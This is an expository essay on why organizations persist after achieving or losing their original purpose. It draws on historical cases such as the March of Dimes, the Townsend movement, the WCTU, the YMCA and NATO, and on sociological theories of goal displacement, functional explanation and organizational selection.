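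The rule is attractive because it takes the decision away from the people with the most to lose if the organization closes, who will rarely conclude that it has become unnecessary. It also lets donors decide again where their money goes. Someone who gave a dime to fight polio had not agreed to fund arthritis research, and if the foundation had closed, O'Connor would have had to persuade people to support a new charity. The fall in income suggests that many would have refused.

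But the wording applies only if other institutions are stronger in the new field, so it gives no reason to close when nobody else is doing the work. By that test, the arthritis programme was the weak part of the 1958 plan, because an arthritis charity already existed, and O'Connor eventually gave the programme up. The birth defects programme is easier to justify. Maciariello's complaint is about the organization half a century later, when many other bodies worked on the health of babies, and he gives no figures to support the comparison. A charity might have been right to continue in 1958 and have much less reason to continue now.

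Drucker described a different failing, in which a public-service institution grows frustrated as it nears its objective and works harder at what it is already doing. O'Connor and his colleagues instead began looking for other work before they had finished. They could also have kept to the foundation's original purpose by fighting polio abroad, where it went on paralysing children long after it had become rare in the United States. Baghdady and Maddock do not mention the leaders discussing this option.

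Self-preservation and the sound use of a working organization both explain most of what the leaders did. The two explanations differ where the foundation's interests conflicted with those of the sick. The end of patient aid and the criterion about small gifts point to self-preservation. Giving up arthritis points to the other explanation, although by 1964 a narrower mission was also in the foundation's interest. O'Connor most likely wanted from the start to keep the foundation going, and then looked conscientiously for something worthwhile for it to do. He sincerely believed in its value, but nobody had asked him to show that continuing was better than closing.

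### From birth defects to premature birth

The charity took the name of its old fundraising campaign in 1976, when it became the March of Dimes Birth Defects Foundation. It became the March of Dimes Foundation in 2007. Its work moved gradually from birth defects to pregnancy in general. In the 1970s it promoted regional networks of intensive care units for newborn babies, which replaced the centres of the 1960s. From 1970 its chapters held sponsored walks, which became as popular as the old dime campaigns.

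The March of Dimes had at least one clear success. In 1998 it began a campaign to persuade women to take folic acid, a vitamin that reduces the risk of birth defects of the brain and spine. The number of babies born with these defects fell, partly because the federal government required manufacturers to add the vitamin to grain products.

In 2003 the March of Dimes took up premature birth, aiming to cut the rate by at least 15 per cent by 2010. It formally added prematurity to its mission in 2005. The rate kept rising, and in 2008 the charity extended the campaign to 2020. Its leaders deserve credit for setting a target that they could miss. But unlike polio, premature birth has many causes and no single vaccine could end it, so the charity is unlikely to complete its mission again, as it did under O'Connor. March of Dimes' *History*, a web page from 2016, described the original mission as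 accomplished and the current one as improving the health of babies by preventing birth defects, infant mortality and premature birth.

By about 2007 the March of Dimes had 52 chapters, more than 3 million volunteers and revenue of over $244 million. Its revenue was nearly four times what it collected in 1954, its best year of fundraising against polio, but consumer prices had risen more than sevenfold, so in real terms it was raising roughly half as much. In 2016 it gave researchers more than $5 million. It now describes its purpose as a world of healthy mothers and strong babies.

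## What other organizations did when their purpose ended

The polio foundation's leaders could name the day it achieved its purpose, but few organizations get so clear a signal. Congress gave the followers of the Townsend pension movement a much smaller pension than they had demanded. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union won national prohibition, which was later repealed. The paying members of the Young Men's Christian Association (YMCA) came to want something other than what its founders meant to provide, and the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) lost the enemy it had been formed to resist. All of them carried on, and researchers have studied how each did so.

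### A pension movement overtaken by Social Security

Francis Townsend, a doctor in Long Beach, California, set out his plan in a letter to a local newspaper in early 1933. The Social Security Administration's *The Townsend Plan Movement* says the size of the response surprised him. He wanted the government to pay everyone over 60 a pension of $200 a month. According to the Los Angeles Times (1985), a 2 per cent national sales tax would have paid for it, and pressure from his millions of supporters made it possible for Congress to approve Roosevelt's less generous Social Security system. When Social Security began paying benefits in 1940, the maximum was $41.20 a month, about a fifth of what Townsend wanted.

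Social Security therefore superseded the movement's goal without achieving it. Loyal members could fairly say that most of the work remained, but politicians could now point to Social Security in response.

The sociologist Sheldon Messinger examined the result in 1955. He observed that a movement's organizations may stay intact long after the movement has lost its impetus, and that researchers had rarely studied how they adapt. His evidence came largely from the Townsend organization, including its membership figures and its appeals to members. By the early 1950s it had lost well over nine-tenths of its peak membership. The remaining clubs devoted much of their time to cards and other recreation, and headquarters raised money by selling members products such as vitamins, though the pension plan was still the official goal. Messinger concluded that the leaders had turned from carrying out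 the movement's values to maintaining its structure, even when that meant sacrificing its mission.

Much of the activity he describes already existed in 1936. *Townsend Plan*, an encyclopedia entry, describes the organization in that year, when it claimed more than three and a half million members and had collected over twenty million signatures on its petitions. Townsend's partner, Robert Clements, was already using card parties, quilting bees and raffles to draw people to meetings, and the sale of licence plates, tyre covers and badges already raised money for the national treasury. The purpose of these activities changed later. A raffle in 1936 brought people into a hall where they would sign a petition. If the raffle was the reason for the meeting fifteen years later, that was goal displacement. But the change was probably more gradual than a comparison of the movement's best and worst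 years suggests.

Jobs also contributed to the decline of the Townsend movement. Its members were poor old people, and it would have lost some of them as they found work, whatever Congress did about pensions. During the Second World War, Time reported that up to 40 per cent of Townsend club members in Long Beach and San Diego had gone back to work, as salesmen, plant guards and packers. In Los Angeles, Western Union was hiring messengers in their late seventies.

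The leaders' financial interests are unclear. In 1936 Clements told a House committee that the plan now belonged exclusively to Townsend and his brother Walter, who under California law could dissolve the organization at any time and keep its assets. Time reported that Townsend maintained the plan belonged to the Americans who supported it. Clements was a former partner and may have had a grudge. If he was right, though, Townsend could have profited from closing the organization, unlike Michels's party officials, who would lose their living if the party broke up. But closing would have paid him only once, while continuing would pay him for as long as members bought badges. He campaigned until he died in 1960, which is consistent with either a financial motive or sincere belief.

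Tolbert and Hiatt group the Townsend study with those of the polio foundation and the YMCA, and note that researchers in this literature worry much less than Michels did about leaders exploiting ordinary members. In the Townsend case Michels's worry seems justified, since the people who bought the vitamins were old and had little money.

### A temperance union that kept its goal

The members of the Woman's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU) took nearly the opposite course. The union grew out of protests in the 1870s, when women sang and prayed for an end to the sale and drinking of alcohol. It was instrumental in securing the Eighteenth Amendment of 1919, which banned the alcohol trade throughout the United States. The women kept the union open, and had reason to, because many people disliked the law and it needed defending. When the country repealed the amendment in 1933, the union had its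 old goal back, but far fewer people shared it.

Gusfield (1955) studied the local leaders of the Woman's Christian Temperance Union between 1885 and 1950 in *Social Structure and Moral Reform*, using their husbands' occupations to measure their social position. Over that period, the union increasingly drew its leaders from lower socioeconomic groups. In the nineteenth century, well-placed women had offered temperance as a solution to the problems of the poor. Gusfield argued that after the repeal of Prohibition, the union no longer represented the dominant classes, and its doctrine came to express moral indignation at the way the upper middle class lived.

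Perrow asked what an organization will give up to survive, and the answer here is unusual. The members kept total abstinence and gave up social standing, when they could have promoted moderate drinking or the treatment of alcoholics, either of which would have been easier to defend in respectable company. Gusfield's comparison begins half a century before Repeal, so some of the shift may reflect other changes, such as new clubs and careers that drew wealthier women away. It also can't show whether the better-off women left in disgust or died and were not replaced.

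The union still existed fifty years later. For *Have You Heard the Tramping of the New Crusade?*, Rollins (2005) studied it for two years, attending meetings and conventions, interviewing and surveying members, and running focus groups. According to its 1999 anniversary proclamation, the union had 39 state unions and 450 local ones, and its members pressed city halls to shut down crack houses, opposed the legalization of marijuana, and encouraged restaurants to serve good food without alcohol. Abolishing alcohol had become less prominent, which Rollins interpreted as apparent goal displacement.

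Rollins's best evidence is a list of alcohol-free restaurants that the union honoured. It included McDonald's, Burger King and Taco Bell, which had never sold alcohol as part of their business, so praising them changed nobody's conduct. Rollins remarks that the union might instead have canvassed convenience stores and rewarded those that agreed to stop selling alcohol. The range of causes in the proclamation is weaker evidence, because it includes older campaigns for women's votes, the eight-hour day and kindergartens, and the union had pursued other causes alongside temperance for most of its life.

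To explain the union's persistence, Rollins drew on Marshall Meyer and Lynne Zucker's 1989 book on what they called permanently failing organizations. These perform badly for years without closing, like colleges that never fill their classrooms. Meyer and Zucker argued that organizations become less likely to die as they age, although their performance does not improve. Rollins thought the union differed because a half-empty college fails at something other colleges manage to do, whereas hardly anyone else was still trying to do what the union wanted. She called the union a "Permanently Dying Organization".

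Rollins named four things that kept the union going. Alcohol remained a public issue on which the union had found a small place among national organizations. Its members were mostly old, and they shared conservative religious beliefs. They also had rituals, including abstinence pledges and stories about the union's founders, that tied them to its past. Rollins thought that members understood how strong the alcohol industry was and had to some degree exchanged the original purpose for companionship and ritual. This is plausible, but she learned it from women who had stayed. Many of the women who left were presumably also old and religiously conservative, so age and religion may do little to explain why others stayed.

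### The YMCA's customers and NATO's governments

The YMCA changed its goal so thoroughly that many of its present users may not know the original one. Young drapery workers founded it in London in 1844 to win young men in the cities to evangelical Protestantism, and it reached the United States in 1851. A century later it ran swimming pools, lodgings, classes and clubs for people of both sexes, all ages and many faiths. Mayer Zald and Patricia Denton traced this change in a 1963 article, using the American association's history and analyzing how it was organized and financed.

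Zald and Denton attributed the YMCA's shift from evangelism to general services mainly to its "enrolment economy", meaning that it depended on fees from the people who used it. A branch could go on offering Bible classes only if enough people came, while the gymnasium paid for itself. Local branches had enough independence to try things out, and the lay businessmen on their boards did not insist on doctrine. The secretaries who ran the branches had no strong professional creed to defend. The association could also describe nearly any wholesome activity as building character, so its leaders never had to announce that they had dropped the old purpose.

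By the definitions used so far, the YMCA's change was displacement that ended in succession. The gymnasium began as a way to bring young men within reach of the Gospel and became a main reason for the association's existence, and the association later widened its official goal to fit. This didn't require anyone to want the YMCA to last for its own sake. A branch secretary who cancelled an empty class and added a popular one was doing his job, and thousands of such decisions changed the whole association. Leaders' self-interest seems less important here than customers' willingness to pay.

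Zald and Denton explained the association's adaptation after it had happened, and another association with the same features might have adapted badly. Their case adds a contrast with the temperance union, which depended on its members' devotion and had no customers whose choices would have shown that demand had moved elsewhere.

Twelve governments founded NATO in 1949, mainly to defend Western Europe against the Soviet Union. The Warsaw Pact, the rival alliance, dissolved in July 1991, and the Soviet Union in December. Neorealists, who explain alliances mainly by the threats that states face, expected NATO to weaken once the Soviet threat was gone. Instead, its members adopted a new strategy in 1991, opened a programme of cooperation with former enemies in 1994, and sent a large force to keep the peace in Bosnia at the end of 1995.

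In 1996, Robert McCalla compared this record with the predictions of different theories. He argued that the level of threat could not account for it. Theories of organization do better because they predict that an alliance with a permanent staff and established routines will resist closure and look for new work. Theories of international institutions add that governments find it easier to adapt existing rules and habits of consultation than to negotiate new ones.

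Celeste Wallander (2000) made the argument about cost more precise by distinguishing assets that serve only one task from assets that serve many. NATO's plans for stopping a Soviet armoured attack across Germany were of little use in the Balkans, but its joint command, common technical standards and procedures for settling disagreements could all be used there. She traced how the allies applied these to the problems of the 1990s. On her account, an institution whose assets were all designed for a threat that had vanished would have been much more likely to lapse. Basil O'Connor had defended the polio foundation in similar terms.

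Wallander's theory could in principle be proved wrong, since a researcher could list an institution's assets before its purpose ends and then see whether it survives. The theory is easier to satisfy when applied to a single alliance that did survive. It also does little to identify who wanted NATO to survive. NATO acts by agreement among its member governments, each of which helps pay for it and could leave. Its officials in Brussels had reason to preserve their jobs, but their plans needed every member's consent, so the papers record agreement whether the idea started with the staff or with the governments.

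It is also debatable whether the alliance's purpose had really ended. Some governments had always valued NATO for tying the United States to Europe and containing old rivalries in the West, and neither use depended on the Soviet Union. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, defence against Moscow became the alliance's main task again, and Finland and Sweden joined. Governments that kept NATO in 1991 partly as insurance made a sound decision, although for the next thirty years it would have looked the same as institutional inertia.

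### When success is likely to end a movement organization

In 1966 Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash tried to draw general propositions from cases like these, including some about what happens after an organization succeeds. They argued that how a movement organization changes depends on the organization and its surroundings, whereas sociologists following Weber and Michels had tended to assume that all such organizations become conservative, bureaucratic and devoted to maintaining themselves.

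Zald and Ash thought an organization's survival depended partly on what members get out of belonging. They used Peter Clark and James Q. Wilson's distinction between material incentives, such as pay; solidary ones, such as friendship and prestige; and purposive ones, the satisfaction of serving a cause. Success removes purposive incentives at once but not solidary ones. Zald and Ash therefore expected organizations to last better if they offered solidary incentives and sought to change individuals, and to vanish more readily if they relied on purposive incentives and sought to change society. The work of changing individuals also never ends, because there are always new individuals.

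An organization that other organizations set up for a joint campaign is more likely to disappear after success than one with its own ties to individual supporters. The sponsors can withdraw their money and staff together and return to their own work. An organization with its own supporters still has their addresses and local meetings, and the supporters are used to donating.

Organizations with specific goals are more likely to disappear after they succeed than those with broad ones, because everyone can see when a specific goal has been met. The YMCA's goal of building character had no clear end point.

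The propositions account fairly well for the temperance union, which sought to change individuals and offered its members companionship and ritual. The Townsend organization had a very specific goal, but it also had local clubs that people enjoyed. Zald and Ash also described organizations they called becalmed, which have kept a place in society but have stopped growing and are no nearer their goal. They thought these organizations were the most likely to follow Michels's pattern, with leaders in control and members who no longer care much about the cause.

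The polio foundation is a harder case for the propositions. Its specific goal should have made it likely to close, but its own network of volunteers, many of whom had joined for reasons other than polio, should have helped it continue. It did continue, but because the propositions do not specify which factor should weigh more, they would have fitted a closure equally well. They also rest partly on published studies of the organizations they seem to explain, so they need to be tested on fresh cases. A few such tests have been done. Sociologists who tested nine of the propositions on the small organizations behind two anti-pornography crusades found them generally supported. They attributed the exceptions to the leaders' outlook, the specificity of the goals and the members' incentives. The theory already includes the last two, but leaders' outlook plays little part in its propositions about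 success, and it was probably decisive for the polio foundation.

### How many government agencies survive

Researchers have counted whole populations of organizations to find out how common survival is, which case studies cannot show. Government agencies are the easiest to count because official manuals list them.

Herbert Kaufman, a political scientist, asked in a 1976 book whether government organizations are immortal. He identified 175 organizations inside the main departments of the United States government in 1923 and found that 148 of them, or 85 per cent, still existed in 1973. That is a loss of about a third of one per cent a year. Kaufman thought that their basis in statute, sympathetic committees in Congress, clients who benefited from their work and the loyalty of their own staff all helped protect them.

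David Lewis reached a very different figure in 2002, finding that 62 per cent of the agencies the United States government created between 1946 and 1997 had been terminated by 1997. He called the immortality of agencies a myth.

Both results can be true because they measure different things. Kaufman's 175 agencies had already lasted until 1923, some of them since the early years of the republic, and many weaker agencies had presumably disappeared by then. Lewis tracked each agency from its creation, so his count includes the early years, when organizations are usually most fragile. Kaufman also compared only two dates, so an agency created in 1933 and abolished in 1945 appears in neither of his lists. The New Deal and the Second World War produced many such agencies.

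Kaufman and Lewis also studied different populations. Kaufman looked only at bodies inside the departments, where a bureau answers to a cabinet secretary and often rests on a long-established statute. Lewis also included agencies outside the departments, many of which were created for one president's programme. His figure may understate how many agencies will eventually close, since he could follow an agency created in 1995 for only two years.

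Kaufman counted an organization as alive as long as it remained a distinct unit, even if it moved to another department, changed its name or took on other duties. This rule works well for studying whether organizations last but poorly for studying whether their purposes do, because a bureau that had abandoned everything it was founded to do would still count among the 148 survivors. Counting terminations can also mislead, because a purpose outlives its agency when Congress abolishes the agency and hands its work to a new one.

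Lewis found that political turnover was a main cause of agency termination, and that an agency is most at risk when its opponents come to power. This implies that agencies are seldom closed because they finished their work, or at least that opponents play a larger part than completion does. It also suggests that a long-lived agency may owe its survival to allies in office as much as to its own staff's efforts to protect it.

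### International organizations that exist but do little

Governments can also let an international organization die. A 2020 study by Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni covered intergovernmental organizations, which states set up by formal agreement, from 1815 to 2015, and found that more than a third of those ever created had ceased to exist. That is a high share for institutions that scholars had often described as almost impossible to close. The period included two world wars and the end of several empires, so some of the organizations ended because the states or alliances that founded them had collapsed or dissolved. The Warsaw Pact, for example, lost its purpose in the same year as NATO, but the governments it depended on had also fallen.

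Julia Gray (2018) pointed out that a count of surviving organizations can include some that have an office, a letterhead and an annual meeting but accomplish next to nothing. She sorted international economic organizations by what they did, and found that about 52 per cent were alive and working and about 10 per cent were dead. The remaining 38 per cent were what she called zombies, which continued to operate without making real progress towards their mandates.

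About nine in ten of Gray's organizations still formally existed, but only about half were doing their job. The share of zombies, which existed without doing their job, is the closest of these figures to a measure of survival without purpose. Gray linked the difference partly to staff, finding that organizations did better when their secretariats had some independence and could attract able people. Capable officials are unlikely to stay in an inactive organization if they can find work in an active one, so a weak organization tends to keep the people with the fewest alternatives, who also have the most to lose if it closes. Michels described officials with a similar stake in their organization's survival, although nobody need have planned for them to collect in these ones.

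Some zombie organizations may never have had a purpose beyond a signing ceremony, since governments sometimes want the appearance of cooperation more than the substance. In that case, the organization's operative goal was modest from the start, and it is meeting that goal.

### What the counts leave out

These counts do not show whether an organization had achieved its mission. A table of agencies lists both a wartime board that closed because the war was over and a regulator that a hostile president abolished as terminations. To learn how often organizations outlive success, a researcher would need to start with organizations that had succeeded on a date outsiders would accept, then count how many were still open ten years later. Official manuals do not list achievements, and, as the temperance and Townsend cases show, people often disagree about whether an organization has achieved its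 mission.

The case studies have a different weakness, a bias toward organizations that survived. A sociologist who wants to attend meetings and interview members needs an organization that still holds meetings. Sills, Messinger, Gusfield, Zald and Denton, and Rollins all studied bodies that had survived in some form. An organization that closed leaves few records, if any, and seldom presents a puzzle that would attract a researcher. The literature would therefore be full of survivors even if most successful campaigns closed promptly.

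Some organizations disband once they achieve their purpose. The Association Against the Prohibition Amendment, which wealthy businessmen largely financed, did so soon after Repeal in December 1933, while the temperance women it had defeated carried on. The Association had a specific goal, which Zald and Ash associated with closure, although several of its leaders founded the American Liberty League in 1934 to oppose the New Deal.

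An organization can also let go of finished work without closing. *Maintaining Goals in a Mutual-Benefit Association* (Hudson, 1978) described an association that operated on the principle that other bodies should take over each of its programmes. They did so often enough that no programme became permanent, and no internal group could use one to dominate the rest. A lay board kept the important decisions out of the hands of the professional staff, and supervisors often earned less than the professionals they supervised, so there was little to gain by building up a department. The association's members had made handing over work routine, whereas the polio foundation's leaders faced the question only once.

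## Whether survival-seeking can arise when no member intends it

The members of Hudson's association routinely handed over their programmes to other bodies. Few of the other organizations described so far had this habit, and writers tend to make the organization the subject of the sentence, as in "the party protected its position" or "the charity found a new cause". This shorthand is harmless if it means that particular officials did these things. Some theorists mean more by it, holding that an organization can move towards its own survival even when nobody inside is trying to keep it going.

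Philip Selznick came closest to the view that an organization can seek survival without any member intending it, since he thought that organizations have needs of their own. Peter Clark and James Q. Wilson attributed an organization's persistence to its executives, who must keep giving members reasons to stay. Sociologists have read Robert Michels as saying that an organization survives because its leaders would lose out if it closed. Michael Hannan and John Freeman instead studied whole populations of organizations, in which some kinds outlast others whatever their members want.

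### Needs that belong to the organization

Selznick's view is most persuasive over long periods. An agency's staff may change completely in thirty years while its alliances, its procedures and the subjects it avoids stay much the same. A newcomer proposes something, her senior colleagues wince, and she learns not to propose it again, often without finding out what the original trouble was. A researcher who asked every official about his motives would miss what had stayed constant. Selznick started from the constant part, the needs he thought every organization must meet to maintain itself, and interpreted day-to-day conduct by how it helped meet them. Psychologists reason similarly when they explain a habit as a defence of someone's self-esteem, even if the person has never thought of it that way.

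*Organizational Actors, Character, and Selznick's Theory of Organizations* presents Selznick's theory as a starting point for understanding how organizations cohere as social actors. If an organization is an actor with a character, it is more plausible that it has interests its members do not share.

*What Functions Explain*, a philosophical study of functional explanation, argues that a thing can have a function only for a system that can be said to have a good of its own. An animal has one, so we can say what its heart is for. A charity's staff, donors and patients each have their own good, and these can conflict, so it is less clear whose interests count as the charity's. In 1960 the polio foundation ended its aid to patients, while headquarters kept its research. Anyone who calls that decision good for the foundation is tacitly siding with headquarters.

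Tolbert and Hiatt describe a related division among researchers. Much recent work treats an organization as a single actor with one coherent set of preferences, while other studies treat it as a group of factions competing for control, so that the organization's conduct reflects whichever coalition is winning. Tolbert and Hiatt suspect that the single-actor view has lasted partly because it is easier to derive predictions from it, even though it conflicts with most people's experience of working in organizations.

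An organization needs whatever it would fail without, but needing something does not produce it. A shop's need for customers does not bring any in, and organizations close every day with their needs unmet. If an organization survives because an alliance met its need for security, we still have to find out how the alliance came about.

### Elster's objection to functional explanation

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster turned this difficulty into a general objection to functional explanation, which accounts for a practice by its benefit to the whole system instead of by anyone's reasons for it. In the strongest form, which Elster (1994) associates with the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski in *Functional Explanation*, every social phenomenon has beneficial consequences that explain it, whether or not anyone intends or recognizes them.

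In *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982), Elster separated such claims from a more modest one, derived from the eighteenth-century satirist Bernard Mandeville, that institutions often benefit some dominant economic or political structure although the people involved neither intended the benefit nor know where it comes from. This may well be true, but it describes a consequence and doesn't explain why the institutions exist.

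Suppose a charity's volunteers hold a dinner every year because they enjoy it. The dinner puts the guests in a generous mood and they renew their gifts, but the treasurer credits his annual letter. The dinner benefits the charity, though nobody intended or noticed this. On Elster's account, the benefit explains the dinner only if it also keeps the dinner going, through a chain of causes that passes through the charity. This could happen if the gifts pay for the hall, because the volunteers would have nowhere to eat if the guests stopped giving. But if the volunteers pay for the hall themselves, the benefit doesn't explain the dinner, however much money it raises.

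Biologists can usually explain a trait by its function without tracing the particular mechanism, because natural selection provides a general one. Animals with better hearts leave more offspring, who inherit those hearts. Elster thought that social science has no equally general process, so anyone who explains a social practice by its function has to show the particular mechanism.

He also noticed how easily people rescue such explanations by changing the time scale. If a practice harms an organization this year, a defender can say that it will pay off in ten. But an unplanned loop depends on effects that have already happened, so the early harm should end or weaken the practice before the benefit arrives. Only someone who foresees the benefit will accept the loss. Basil O'Connor committed the polio foundation to the Salk Institute while its income was low and its chapters owed millions to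 hospitals. If that decision helped the foundation last, it did so because he foresaw the benefit, and the foundation's survival was planned.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended functional explanation against Elster. According to Roemer (1986), in *Analytical Marxism*, both men thought it important to trace historical change back to individuals acting rationally, but they disagreed about whether one must understand the mechanism behind an event to explain it. Cohen thought an event could be explained before its mechanism was understood. In one of his examples, someone who saw firms growing in industry after industry where large firms produce more cheaply than small ones could reasonably conclude that they grew because size cut their costs, before learning whether managers had planned the growth or competition had removed the small firms.

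Cohen's argument seems right where there are many comparable cases, but the history of one charity can't show a pattern across cases. Cohen was also willing to leave open how a benefit leads to a practice, which is the question here. Planning by managers and the removal of small firms both connect a benefit to a practice, but only planning requires anyone to have intended the result.

By Elster's standard, Selznick's list of organizational needs supplies no mechanism, but his history of the TVA does, because it names officials with college backgrounds who judged new proposals by their effect on the colleges. The history would explain just as much without any reference to the agency's needs.

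### Why executives keep an organization going

In "Incentive Systems" (1961), Clark and Wilson held, much like Selznick, that an organization seeks to persist, but they traced this to the work of its executives. Members spend their pay, the pleasure of a meeting fades, and a victory stops satisfying those who won it, so executives must keep finding new incentives to hold them. When members begin to want something else, executives change what they offer. If the new incentive requires a new activity, the organization's work changes too, and eventually perhaps its stated purpose.

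The theory implies that organizations differ in how easily their leaders can change direction. Leaders who keep their members through material benefits can usually change the goal if the benefits continue. Those who offer companionship and status need only find activities that are sociable and respectable. Leaders whose members joined for a cause have the least freedom, because changing the cause takes away what the members came for. The YMCA's secretaries therefore had more freedom to change direction than the leaders of the temperance union.

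The mechanism in this account is ordinary. An executive sees attendance fall, holds a raffle, and keeps the raffle if people come back. She wants a full hall on Tuesday and enough money to pay the caretaker on Friday, and she need not care whether the organization exists in twenty years. The organization lasts as long as someone in her post keeps dealing with such problems.

To close an organization, someone has to propose it, persuade a board, settle the debts, dismiss the staff and distribute the assets. Continuing needs no proposal, because it consists of hundreds of small tasks, each with its own reason. An organization whose members were all indifferent to its future would therefore probably carry on for some time, until the money or the volunteers ran out. I think this difference explains more survival than attachment to the organization does, although its effect is hard to measure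 because minutes don't record decisions that nobody proposed.

The weak point of Clark and Wilson's theory is its assumption that executives will keep trying to maintain the organization. Some executives decide instead that the work is finished. To explain why most do not, we have to consider their own stake in the organization, which was Michels's starting point.

### When leaders' private interests add up

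Michels held that leaders defend the organization because they make their living from it. Tolbert and Hiatt extend the argument to business corporations, using Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means's 1932 study of publicly traded companies. Managers are supposed to represent shareholders, much as party officials are supposed to represent members, and Tolbert and Hiatt see the same problem of control in both.

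Members who all benefit from an organization's survival may still not act to save it. For example, a union might have forty officials who would all lose their salaries if it collapsed, but saving it would take months of unpleasant work. Each official would benefit from the union's survival whether or not he helped, so each would prefer to leave the work to the others. If they all did so, the union would collapse even though they all wanted it to continue. The economist Mancur Olson made this problem famous in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

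Michels's description of leaders partly explains how an organization can seek survival without any member intending it. Tolbert and Hiatt note that, in Michels's account, leaders who recognize a common interest in keeping their posts begin to protect one another from members who want to discipline or remove them. The leaders also bring the heads of a rebellion into the inner circle, which leaves the rebels without leaders of their own. An official who stays out of these arrangements can expect no protection when members turn against him. Most of what keeps a union alive, though, is work that officials are already paid to do and would lose their salaries for neglecting.

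Michels's account therefore explains survival-seeking by what people want. But an official who wants his salary does not necessarily care about the union itself. He would leave for a better post, and the union would replace him with someone in the same position.

### Keeping a failing organization open

The people with the most to lose from a closure are often not the leaders. In *Permanently failing organizations*, Meyer and Zucker (1989) disputed economists' long-held view that more efficient organizations constantly replace inefficient ones. They treated performance and persistence as needing separate explanations. Rollins's comparison for the temperance union comes from this book.

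In their explanation, everyone connected with a firm wants it to continue while it does well. When its profits fall, its owners want to close it and invest elsewhere. The employees, the suppliers and the town have fewer alternatives, so the firm's poor performance gives them more reason to defend it. If they have enough power, through votes, strikes, loans or public subsidy, the firm stays open and continues to do badly.

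The Rath Packing Company, a meat packer in Waterloo, Iowa, is a similar case. After years of losses, its workers took a majority of the shares in 1980, financing the purchase with concessions on their pay and benefits. The company filed for bankruptcy in 1983 and closed in 1985. Investors seeking only a return would hardly have bought it, but the workers wanted to save their jobs.

Rath's workers meant the company to survive, so its extra years were planned, though not by the people who had founded or financed it. Other dependents prolong an organization's life without planning to. A supplier, for example, may keep delivering to a nearly insolvent customer because he would lose the money he is already owed if the customer went bankrupt.

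The argument also applies to charities and public agencies, which have founders and funders instead of owners. A government that would like to stop funding an international secretariat may keep paying the annual subscription to avoid a dispute with the secretariat's staff, its host city and a few small member states. The secretariat then survives on very little money and accomplishes little.

### Sorting without any change of aims

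Selection can work without anyone aiming at survival, even indirectly. Hannan and Freeman (1977), in *The population ecology of organizations*, complained that most organization theory was about adaptation, in which leaders notice changes in their surroundings and adjust. They argued that organizations are largely inert, or that researchers can treat them as inert. If so, a population of organizations changes mainly because some close and others open.

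In 1977 Hannan and Freeman took inertia as a starting point, but in "Structural Inertia and Organizational Change" (1984) they argued that selection produces it. Customers, courts and funders prefer organizations that do the same thing reliably and can account rationally for what they have done. To manage this, an organization has to reproduce its structure day after day through routines that people stop questioning, and those routines make it hard to change. Organizations that resist change are therefore more likely to last. Hannan and Freeman thought stated goals were among the hardest features to change. An organization that alters its core features takes on some of the risks of a new one, since its staff have to learn new roles and its supporters have to decide again whether to trust it.

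Hannan later worked the idea out in formal logic with László Pólos and Glenn Carroll. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited I* (2002), they deduced that more significant changes have a larger effect on an organization's risk of closing, and that the risk also rises with the time spent reorganizing. In *The evolution of inertia* (2004), they proved that the median level of inertia rises over time in a population that no new organizations enter. The effect is stronger where an organization's parts are intricately connected and its structure is opaque, presumably because leaders then begin reorganizations without knowing how far they will spread. These results are deductions and depend on their assumptions.

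The theory is also about a different kind of persistence from the polio foundation's. Inert organizations go on doing what they did before, whereas O'Connor changed the foundation's stated goal. Hannan and Freeman would regard that change as dangerous, and the charity's lost volunteers and insolvent chapters partly support their view. But keeping the old goal would have been dangerous too, because few people would have gone on giving money to fight a disease that had nearly disappeared. Selection for inertia favours an organization like the temperance union, whose members kept the goal while their numbers fell. It doesn't explain why other organizations look for new goals.

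Selection can mislead an observer, as an invented example shows. Imagine 1,000 organizations that all complete their missions in the same year. In 800 of them, the members vote to close immediately. The other 200 adopt a new goal and then close at a rate of 3 per cent a year. After 25 years, 200 × 0.97²⁵, or about 93, remain. A researcher who arrives then will find only organizations that have outlived their missions, and she may well conclude that organizations never close once their missions are complete. In fact, four in five closed on time, but they are no longer there for her to observe. None of the 93 has changed its character since it decided to continue.

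Suppose now that the 200 organizations differ. Half have a rule, left over from a cautious founder, that a tenth of all income goes into a reserve. Those with the rule close at 1 per cent a year, and those without it close at 5 per cent. After 25 years, about 78 organizations with the rule remain and about 28 without it, so the share with the rule has risen from a half to nearly three-quarters, although no organization adopted it in that time. The yearly closure rate for the whole group has also fallen, from 3 per cent to about 2, because the more fragile organizations closed and not because any organization learned to survive. This may explain some of the well-known tendency of older organizations to close less often.

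The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates the limits of such reasoning with a room that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read, but to explain why a particular child can read, we need to know about her lessons. Similarly, sorting explains why our researcher meets only organizations that outlived their missions, but not why the members of any one of them voted to continue. They may have had excellent reasons, or planned it for years as O'Connor did.

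Sorting can also happen inside a single organization. Members who joined for the cause tend to leave once they have won, while those who joined for companionship stay. The average member then cares less about the original purpose, although no member has changed her mind. The inactive international bodies that Julia Gray studied may have changed in a similar way, if their ablest officials left for more active organizations.

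### Whether organizations copy one another's ways of lasting

In the example of the 200 organizations, selection could only reduce their number, so those with a reserve rule fell from 100 to 78 even as their share of the population rose. The number with the rule can grow if new organizations copy surviving ones. Suppose that whenever an organization closes, someone founds a new one and copies the rules of a survivor picked at random. The total stays at 200, and about 147 organizations have the reserve rule after 25 years and about 197 after a century. Without the new organizations, only about 37 would be left after a century.

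More importantly, copying can strengthen the trait, whereas sorting alone can never produce a stricter rule than the strictest one present at the start. A founder who copies imperfectly may put a fifth of income into the reserve when the organization she copied put in a tenth. If her organization lasts longer, later founders are more likely to copy it. After enough rounds, organizations might be much better at surviving than any of the first 200, even if nobody designed them to be. Whether organizations can be said to evolve a capacity to survive depends on whether something like this happens.

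Organizations copy one another. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organizations in the same field come to look alike for three reasons. Governments and funders impose the same requirements on all of them. Leaders who are unsure what to do imitate organizations that seem successful. Professionals who trained in the same schools bring the same ideas to each employer. This account competes with Hannan and Freeman's, in which organizations are alike because those that differed have closed. A researcher who sees only the resemblance cannot tell which process produced it.

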